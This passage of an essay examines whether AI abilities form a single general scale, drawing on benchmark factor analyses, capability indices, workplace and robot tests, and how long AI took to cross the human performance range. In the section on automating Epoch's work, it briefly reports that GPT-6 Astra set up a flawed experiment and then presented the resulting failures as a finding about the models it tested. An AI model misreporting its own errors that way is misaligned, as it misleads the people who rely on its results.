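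The sliver is tiny. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 30 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a billion combinations of facts. It can give either answer for each combination, so the number of possible rules has about 323 million digits. But nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers, which any computer could learn only by storing them. Every possible machine is therefore specialised too by LeCun's standard, so the standard cannot show that humans are less general than an AI.

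Hassabis's standard has the opposite weakness. A home computer with unlimited time and extra memory could also run any program, including any learning program. If that makes a system general, then the home computer, the village idiot and Einstein all qualify, and the word does not help to rank them. How much a system can learn with the time and memory it has is what matters in practice, and that is a matter of degree.

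The two men disagree less about what a machine would have to do. Goldfeder and colleagues quote Hassabis's description of AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Their own goal is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important humans do, and can also do useful things humans cannot. Although their title includes the word "specialization", this goal would require something like agent C. A forum discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, quotes LeCun as expecting that machines will eventually surpass humans "in all domains where humans are intelligent".

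Hassabis and LeCun also disagreed little about the systems of early 2026. In January, Fortune (2026) reported Hassabis as saying that existing AI was "nowhere near" AGI. The following month, LeCun called large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and complained that no robot could yet do what a cat can do, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. Later in the year, Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years.

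## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

Researchers have given hundreds of language models the same tests, and the models that do best at mathematics usually also do best at programming and science. The correlations tend to be higher than those between mental tests in people. They show only that abilities rise together, not that they are at the same level, so although they seem to support ranking minds on a single scale, an AI system can still be much better at some things than at others, and this is often the case.

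### A general factor in language models

Burnell, Hao and Conway (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is roughly skill at predicting text. These factors were correlated. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. A more general factor could therefore contribute to all three, as *g* does to narrower abilities in people.

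Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample. Their data fit a model with a general factor related to every test and a second factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, but did not fit the groups of abilities they had planned. The average correlation between a test and the general factor was 0.81, so the factor accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance in scores (0.81² ≈ 0.66). Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that Ilić and Gignac preferred "achievement" to "intelligence". The factor resembled accumulated knowledge and skill, and they found little evidence of an ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

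*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) examined 77 base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. The first component was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. The pattern also appears in Danish. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024), one component explained 75 per cent of the variance across eight kinds of test.

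*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) repeats the exercise with newer models. Krakauer does the same, using five tests that cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and doctoral-level science.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance on the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
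| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, allowing for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

Krakauer puts the usual figure for human tests at 40 to 60 per cent. His own figure is higher partly because he used only five tests. But by the formula used in the animal studies, his 90 per cent corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 and the 77 per cent to 0.71, compared with 0.185 in animals.

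### Why the scores move together

Among schoolchildren aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates strongly with reading ability because both increase with age. Psychologists avoid such misleading correlations by comparing people of the same age. Samples of language models are more like a whole school, because they mix early models that do badly on every test with later ones that do well on all of them.

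Krakauer found that release date alone accounts for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each test. If the figure were 60 per cent for all five tests and nothing else connected the scores, every pair of tests would correlate at 0.6, and the first component would account for 68 per cent of the variance. A researcher would then find a strong general factor even though only release date linked the models' abilities.

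Since 77 per cent remains after allowing for the date, something else must also connect the scores. Model size may be one factor, because companies release large and small models at the same time. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values in its network. Krakauer adds that the models share one basic design, the transformer, that their training texts overlap, and that developers tune them to do well on known benchmarks.

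These causes are real, and they are evidence against Pinker's expectation that each ability would need its own engineering. When a company trains a larger language model on more text, the model gets better at arithmetic, code and biology through much the same process, so Pinker was largely wrong about language models.

The general factor may not extend beyond language models. A Go program or the software of a driverless car would fail all five of Krakauer's tests, and a crow couldn't take them. If the sample included hundreds of specialised programs, each excellent at one task and useless at the rest, the correlations would fall. Extra computing power and text raise a transformer's scores on many tests, but a crow's abilities can't be measured by how much of either it has. The general factor in AI therefore supports a ranking of language models, much as the primate studies supported a ranking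 of primates.

Krakauer argues that the factor is already weakening. On four of the tests, the first component's share of the variance was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent over the next few months and 64 per cent after that. But the last figure comes from only four models. Scores from four models can yield at most three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated. Correlations also drop when models approach full marks, because their scores then vary little. With all the models pooled, the first component's share was still 93 per cent.

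He also argues that the factor hides specialisation. After he removed it, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. But that result is almost guaranteed, because when five tests have equal weights in a component, the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to zero. A positive remainder on one test therefore requires a negative one elsewhere. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. The pairs that stayed positive are more interesting because they separate the two mathematics tests. Competition mathematics correlated with doctoral-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with programming.

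### Turning 41 benchmarks into one number

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It needs more than a simple average because few models take every test, and old tests stop being informative once every new model gets nearly full marks. Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its common S-shaped form,

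expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *s* is a slope that shows how quickly scores rise with capability.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a hard one 170, both with a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 160 should score 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and 27 per cent on the hard one. That model's scores on both benchmarks help place them on the same scale. If a newer model scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, its capability is 180, so it should score 95 per cent on the easy one, and nobody needs to test it there.

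The calculation produces one number per model because Epoch AI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, places model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on the same scale, which Epoch compares to chess Elo ratings. Epoch set the units by convention, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number. The spacing between values is also a convention, since a stretched scale with a suitably altered curve would fit the same scores equally well.

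With a positive slope, the formula also predicts that a model with a higher *C* will have a higher expected score on every benchmark, so it should lose only by chance. This prediction fails when researchers add humans to the scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI, and therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The post also cites an Epoch analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, as a sign that even AI models differ along more than one dimension.

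Epoch's scores by subject also show, on a small scale, that a model can lead in one area and trail in another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 164 to 167 in software engineering. These margins are narrow, and *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Fable 5.1's overall score at 166, so two Epoch figures for the same model differ by as much as Astra's overall lead.

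The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival index, and in September 2026 it changed the tests repeatedly within about a week. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, tracked the scores. On one version, Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61. Four days later, after the company dropped a science test that had become too easy and added others, Fable led by 57 to 55. Three days after that, with two more tests in the index, both models scored 53. Fable was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra was better at automating workflows and at software tasks in a text terminal. Changing the mix of tests therefore changed the gap, which is the same problem of arbitrary weights that arose with agents A and B.

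A model's rank can also depend on its settings. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the newer Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index at its maximum effort setting, but tied with its rivals at 62 when set one level lower.

Both indices are still useful for showing that the models of late 2026 are far better than those of 2024 at nearly everything on the list, since almost any sensible weights would give that result. They are least reliable for ranking two leading models from the same month, which is what most newspaper readers want from them.

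### Difficulty in human hours

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty in a more concrete unit, the time a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50 per cent. A model that completed 73 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 50 per cent of one-hour tasks and 27 per cent of four-hour tasks would have a time horizon of one hour. If the required success rate were 80 per cent, a curve fitted to the same results would give a horizon of only about nine minutes.

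Unlike an ECI score, an hour has a meaning outside the index, and two hours is twice one hour. But the measure assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. That seems reasonable for writing software, where longer tasks have more steps that can go wrong. It is false for reversing 1,600 digits, which would take a person a long time but which Gemini 3.1 Pro does perfectly, and for picking up a cup, which takes a person two seconds but is hard for AI. The scale also can't extend to a mouse, which can't do any of the tasks, or far above Einstein, because nobody can time a human on work that no human can finish.

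The measure also assumes that success on tasks a computer can grade represents success at work. METR (2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on real software problems. The model's code passed the maintainers' automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but reviewers who read a sample of it found none that the project could have accepted without changes. AI has improved greatly since then, so the 38 per cent figure is out of date. The gap between passing a test and doing a job may also have shrunk, but it has not disappeared.

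### Equal on the index, unequal at work

AI systems can share a strong general factor even if their profiles are jagged, meaning far above human level in some tasks and below it in others. Suppose three successive models score 10, 20 and 30 per cent on one test and 70, 80 and 90 per cent on another. The scores correlate perfectly, but every model does much worse on the first test. Factor analysis doesn't show such differences because it first rescales every test to the same average.

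Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, had models do tasks from their colleagues' jobs at Epoch, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so the score does not mean that they were 65 per cent of the way to replacing the staff.

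The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the AI models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models.

In November, Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly level at the top of the ECI. On tasks from Epoch's work, Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. If one number captured a model's ability, two models with roughly the same number should do about equally well on new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 17 points. Mowshowitz offers a plausible explanation. He finds that Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and benchmark questions usually state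 exactly what is wanted.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, though, and the October round had only 11. The previous pair of models had tied. Another employer might find a smaller gap, or one that favoured Astra.

### Putting the same models in a robot

A November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis did favour Astra. It put nine language models in charge of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and a camera on its head. Each model wrote code to move the robot, while separate software kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten household and industrial tasks and were then tested in unfamiliar rooms (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). The next table compares the results, which include partial credit, with those from Epoch's office.

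| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's work tasks (%) | 65 | 65 | 82 | 65 |
| Simulated humanoid (out of 100) | 29.1 | 46.1 | 57.5 | 71.0 |

Fable 5.2 is 17 points ahead of Astra at office work and 13.5 points behind at controlling a robot, so neither model is better at both. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Astra improved by 25 points at controlling a robot between versions without improving at office work. Fable improved at both.

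Results varied even more from one robot task to another. All nine models got full marks for steering round packages in a warehouse. Astra played a toy piano perfectly and succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main problem. When a robot did put a box on a shelf, it held the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A person who can play the piano can also put laundry in a washing machine, so the piano score would badly mislead anyone who reasoned from human experience.

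Macphail's warning about contextual variables applies here too. In a separate experiment with physical robot arms, the company Robocurve left the Astra model unchanged but gave it better control software, which let it adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Its success at standing three bottles upright rose from five of ten attempts to all ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Some apparent gaps in an AI's abilities may therefore come from a poor connection to the body it controls.

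RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for robots, shows how an average can mislead. GPT-6 Astra briefly led it, ahead of AI built specially for robots. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* explains that Astra excelled at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements such as putting tubes in a rack. If the benchmark had included a couple more tasks that required precise movements, Astra might not have ranked first.

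Yet robot skills seem to rise with the others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable's score on RoboDojo rose from 27.6 per cent in version 5.1 to 64.9 per cent in version 5.2, with gains even on tasks that Anthropic had never explicitly trained it to do. GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8 per cent. RoboDojo and the humanoid test therefore rank the three models in the same order.

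AI systems also score low but are improving fast on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index uses real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best system did at least as well as the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index first appeared, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 per cent.

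### Savant systems and strange intelligence

As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, the philosopher Susan Schneider calls an AI a "savant system" if it exceeds human ability in at least one respect and falls short in others. She contrasts this with "strict AGI", a machine whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks would be indistinguishable from a normal person's. Chatbots already surpass us in so many ways that engineers would have to make them worse at some things to turn them into strict AGI. Schneider therefore warns that anyone who expects a humanlike machine to signal that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard.

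That warning holds even if intelligence lies on a single line. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the line to a mountain. All climbers who reach the top pass the three-quarter mark, but they can take different paths, so an AI could pass the human level without resembling a human. They go further and deny that this mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

They call human minds familiar intelligence and AI strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They argue that strange intelligence's mistakes are weak evidence of stupidity, even when few people would make them. For example, researchers can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make an image-recognition program label it absurdly. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) suggest that such programs respond consistently to real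 features of the image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, which nobody takes as evidence that we lack general intelligence.

Haznitrama and colleagues provide some of the best evidence of strangeness, because they gave people and models versions of the same simple tests. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and loses marks for reopening boxes already searched. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. When the researchers added a written description that contained no new information, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99. The models had trouble using information they had already been given, whereas people's difficulty was remembering which boxes they had searched. On puzzles like those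 in IQ tests, people similarly did better with pictures and models with text, though the human samples were very small.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect Schneider's savants to be much more likely than a machine that outperforms us in virtually all intellectual tasks. They argue that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture. The first half of this is convincing, but a different architecture is only a reason to expect a different profile of abilities. A machine that was twice as good as us at its worst task and a thousand times as good at its best would have a very different profile from ours and still outperform us at everything. Whether human advantages last depends on how fast the machine's weakest abilities improve, and the robot and freelance scores show some of them improving quickly.

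Unlike an index, the two labels reflect that success at one task may not predict success at another, but they don't show progress. GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 are both savant systems and both strange, although Fable 5.2 is far more capable. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* tries to account for both unevenness and progress. It defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 almost meets that definition. The model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but its weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, so they are harder to describe.

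### Profiles in place of a total

A capability profile reports each ability separately. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of AGI based on such a profile. Krakauer describes their standard as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The definition's list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The list has ten broad domains, including knowledge, mathematics, working memory and vision.

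A profile shows where a machine is weak. Suppose one AI scores 100 per cent in six domains and zero in four, and another scores 60 per cent in all ten. An index with equal weights gives both 60, although the first might be unable to see or to learn anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues also combine their ten scores into a total with equal weights, so anyone who reads only the total can miss these weaknesses. Multiplying the scores and taking the tenth root would give the first AI zero and the second 60. According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, GPT-5 gets about 57 per cent on the ten domains, but about 24 under a formula that penalises uneven profiles.

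The choice of domains is harder to defend for machines than for people. Psychologists grouped human abilities according to which test scores correlate in humans. In Krakauer's data on AI models, school arithmetic grouped with programming, and competition mathematics with science, so a single mathematics score may combine two abilities that vary separately in AI. His sample of 19 models is too small to justify a new list, but the results are a reason not to assume the human list fits. A list based on a well-educated adult also omits any abilities that only machines have.

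Profiles are also awkward to use, because ten scores can't be plotted as a single value on a graph and often don't show which of two models is better. But a profile lets readers weight the scores to suit the job, or check whether one model matches or beats another on all ten. An index doesn't allow this, because readers can't recover the ten scores from their total.

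## How long does AI take to pass from weak to outstanding human performance?

People who put the village idiot next to Einstein on the intelligence scale usually expect AI to get from one to the other almost at once. Grace, who rejects this forecast, describes it as AI crossing the human range "in a blink". *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* quotes Bostrom's version, "the train doesn't stop at Humanville Station". In an example from *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimpanzee in 2030, it might equal an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein a day later.

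Computers have gone from weak to outstanding human performance at several tasks, so we can check the forecast against history. Most took decades, but recognising objects in photographs took about three years, and language models took about five to get from primary school problems to a famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

### From beginner to champion

Chess has the best record because players have numerical ratings. In the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points lower is

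1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means an expected score of 91 per cent at any level of play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts the clock in 1957, when a program played at about 800, the level of a beginner. It stops the clock in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, above the human record of 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen later set. The crossing took 49 years. The starting figure is shaky, since it comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who does not appear to give a source. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but a player can win a match against someone with a higher rating.

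Chess programs improved at a fairly steady rate as they approached and passed the human record. They gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year, and then about 47 a year until July 2020, when the best program was rated 3,558. People and computers mostly play in separate pools, so their ratings are only roughly comparable. Still, programs seem to have taken half a century to cross the human range because it is about 2,000 points wide and they improved steadily.

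*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that AI took more than 30 years to go from beginner level to beating the top-ranked human. Programs were probably better than beginners by 1987, though the evidence is informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked human in 2017.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* estimates about 38 years, using data it describes as somewhat unreliable. The estimate runs from 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated a program on television, to 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. Chinook never beat him. In 2007 researchers worked out how to play draughts perfectly from the starting position, which guarantees at least a draw. A program can't play draughts much better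 than Tinsley did, though there may be more room above the best humans in fields such as physics.

StarCraft, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, came out in 1998. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that as soon as the game was released, a programmer could probably have written a program that beat a new player. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit. This is a high professional level, but it does not show that AlphaStar was better than every human. AlphaStar also played StarCraft II, a sequel from 2010, so the start and end dates for crossing the human range come from different games. Many observers complained that AlphaStar won by giving commands faster and more accurately than any person could. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of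 comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thinks this is mostly correct but finds the comparison harder than it looks. Limiting the program's speed would change the end date.

AI took the least time to pass from weak to outstanding human performance in recognising photographs. In the best-known contest using ImageNet, a large collection of pictures, a program makes five guesses at what each picture shows. Five untrained people tried this task for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and their median score was 81 per cent. A program beat that score in 2012, at least 14 years after the first successful image classifiers. Three years later, another program made errors on 4.5 per cent of the pictures, while the better of two people who had practised made errors on 5.1 per cent.

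| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the human record | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987, beginner | 2017, best human | over 30 |
| Draughts | about 1956, beginner | 1994, close to the champion | about 38 |
| StarCraft | 1998, new player | 2018, high professional | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012, untrained person | 2015, trained person | 3 |

The first and last rows, chess and ImageNet, support opposite views of how long the human range is on the intelligence line. The first complete chess program already played like a beginner, so computers spent almost no time below the human range and 49 years inside it. Hofstadter could cite this as evidence for his long human range. With photographs, computers spent at least 14 years below the range and three inside it, which Yudkowsky could cite for his short one. But ImageNet's human range is narrow partly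 because it runs only from a few untrained volunteers to one careful annotator. Nobody knows how well people would do if they practised the test as seriously as chess.

### Which tasks have a record?

Four of the five rows are about games. AI Impacts acknowledges that most of its examples are board games and that long crossings may be less common elsewhere. It had not properly investigated poker or arithmetic, for example. Unlike most other activities, games have ratings, tournaments and players at every level. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by the same question, began as an attempt to time more crossings but changed direction, partly because researchers had compared some programs only with human experts.

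The choice of tasks could make AI's passage through the human range look slower or faster than it usually is. Early electronic computers multiplied faster than any person as soon as they could multiply at all, so machines crossed the human range in arithmetic in almost no time. Researchers tend to work on hard problems for decades and leave a long record of them, so slow crossings may be overrepresented. But a list of completed crossings leaves out tasks such as loading a dishwasher, which robots still can't do as well as an ordinary person after decades of research.

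The length of the crossing depends as much on the chosen end points as on the task. Alexander once used Go as evidence for a quick crossing. In September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in an even game, and six months later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. But in 1997 the best program had needed a large handicap to beat an 11-year-old. The crossing therefore took six months if it started at the level of a weak professional, or 19 years if it started at the level of a weak child player. In chess, a program gaining 43 rating points a year would need about 32 years to get from an average player's 1,500 to Carlsen's record, and about 16 years from a professional's 2,200.

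Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, is an example from outside games. Doctors diagnose it from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level, though the dates given run from 1996 to 2016. The benchmark has two parts, and the result can also depend on how they are weighted. Sensitivity is the share of diseased eyes detected, and specificity is the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared.

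| | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average eye doctor | 82 | 95 |
| 1996 program | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| Google's 2016 program | 97.5 | 93.4 |

The 1996 program already detected a larger share of disease than the average doctor, but it raised more false alarms. If sensitivity and specificity count equally, the doctor scores 177 and the program 171.9. If sensitivity counts double, the program scores 260.3 and the doctor 259, which would mean AI had already caught up. That lead means little because the figures come from different sets of photographs. But a hospital more worried about missed cases and one more worried about needless referrals could reasonably disagree by 20 years about when AI caught up.

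### Why do similar brains perform so differently?

Because human brains are so alike, we need to explain why AI sometimes takes a long time to pass from weak to outstanding human performance. Grace's explanation was that people carry different numbers of harmful mutations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that every child has one new mutation that slightly harms the brain, and that each such mutation reduces a person's expected number of descendants by 1 per cent. Mutations will build up until the average person carries 100, because selection then removes about one per person each generation, which is as fast as they arise. If each mutation is inherited independently, the standard deviation is about 10, so one person might carry 80 and another 120, and they would differ in ability even though neither had a better brain design.

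The calculation uses only the mutation rate and the strength of selection, not how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace allows one exception, that the harm from a single mutation might be closely related to how hard it is to make an improvement. AI Impacts adds that we could learn more from other discoveries about human variation. For example, if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest making an AI larger would also help a lot.

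Alexander finds this explanation incomplete. Mutations may explain why people vary, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He considers three other explanations.

The first is that brains evolved for other purposes. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one from the blocks, and it does a couple of operations a second on a machine capable of billions. Someone who is bad at chess may be using their brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power. This fits the chess record, since it would put the weakest human players close to the worst play possible. Alexander's own counterexample is driving, which relies on seeing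 and moving, as brains evolved to do. In 2017 he thought that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Alexander's next explanation is that computers are far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so their overall performance falls within the human range. A self-driving car, for example, may have superb reflexes but be confused by ice on the road. Alexander accepted this but was surprised that the average fell within the human range so often. A reader's comment below his essay offers a good answer, which is that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance, and so not in tasks like compiling spreadsheets. The uneven abilities of language models have made Alexander's explanation more convincing than it was in 2017.

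The last is the "Zoological IQ" scale, on which the human range is much longer than the gap between a mouse and the village idiot. Alexander suggests that humans may be to brainpower what whales are to size. Most of the variation in size among animals is among whales, and two subspecies of blue whale differ in absolute size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. This would explain AI's slow crossings of the human range, but he chose the scores to fit them, so the scale has no independent support. The scale also worried him, because if evolution could make humans so much more intelligent so quickly, then intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

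*Two explanations for variation in human abilities* suggests that the two sides are measuring different things. People learn at fairly similar rates but differ enormously in what they have learned. Carlsen has played chess for several hours a day since he was five, so his lead over someone who never plays comes mostly from practice. A mouse could not learn chess however long it practised. The human range would then be short for learning ability and long for competence, which is what all the crossing times above measure. However, the essay's author later wrote that people's learning rates are still highly unequal.

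Whether AI has caught up with humans also depends on whether we measure skill or speed of learning. AlphaGo needed about 100 million games to become as good as Lee Sedol, who had played about 50,000. Its skill went beyond the human range, but because it needed 2,000 times as many games, its speed of learning may still have been below that range. However, programmers had little reason to reduce the number of games, because a computer can play against itself at almost no cost.

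### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025 an X user wrote that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then started a discussion of this reply. He had long regarded the diagram as the most obvious thing Yudkowsky and his circle had got wrong about AI, and thought they had never publicly acknowledged this.

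Yudkowsky's concession was limited. He pointed out that the crossing had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He had also won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject, which was about how soon AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

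One participant objected that the diagram had been about the vast space above Einstein, which recent progress did not affect. Shlegeris agreed and apologised for his reading of Yudkowsky's concession, but Yudkowsky replied that this reading had been correct. Yudkowsky said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", but had not changed his mind about the space above Einstein.

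Five years is short compared with 75, but it is far longer than people in Yudkowsky's circle used to expect. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky predicted a jump in ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". His prediction was about an AI that had started to pull far ahead of everything else, so the past few years do not directly test it. But a participant who had once worked for his institute remembered the circle expecting AI to go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within months at most. Unlike a leap that fast, five years gives governments time to pass laws and the public time to use dozens of intermediate models.

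Some participants argued that the human range is short, but that language models slow down within it because of a peculiarity in how companies train them. A model learns to imitate text written by people. Developers can easily collect billions of ordinary pages, so the model quickly reaches roughly ordinary human ability. There is much less text by geniuses, and progress beyond the ordinary level requires new research.

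If so, progress should have slowed after models reached ordinary ability. Another participant replied that it had not slowed, because measures such as METR's time horizon kept rising at least as fast as before. The defender answered that a single training run takes a model from random output to roughly human ability in months, while each later advance takes human researchers more work. That may be true, but it compares the time to repeat a known method with the time to invent a new one, and the first models to write like a person also came after decades of research.

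Another defence is that knowledge can substitute for intelligence. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone has read, so it can compete with more intelligent people. If performance rises more slowly with added knowledge than with added intelligence, AI will take years to cross a range that a better learner could cross quickly. This is plausible but hard to test without a way to measure intelligence separately from knowledge. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that any general problem-solving ability exists apart from knowing how to solve particular problems.

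A third group thought AI was still crossing the human range, or had not yet entered it. Today's models may be better than the worst professionals at most parts of a job and still be unable to do the whole job alone. Kruer (2026) makes a similar point about programmers in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. Software firms still hire engineers from the bottom quarter of the profession to supervise AI models that would score far above them on benchmarks. This is good evidence that benchmark scores leave out something employers need. But anyone who uses it to defend the old forecast should say in advance what would count as reaching the level of the village idiot, because otherwise they can dismiss any slow crossing by saying it has not properly started.

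### From school problems to Navier–Stokes

Much more evidence for this argument has come from mathematics since 2025. In October 2021 OpenAI reported that its best system solved 55 per cent of a sample of primary school word problems, while a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60 per cent on the same problems. In the summer of 2025 two systems based on language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

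On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether they can "blow up", giving an infinite speed at some point. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and found that the equations can blow up if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The program Lean checked every step of the proof. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Levent Alpöge had solved three closely related problems. In a statement quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster wrote that the important thing was that a mathematician and a language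 model could now do all this work in a month.

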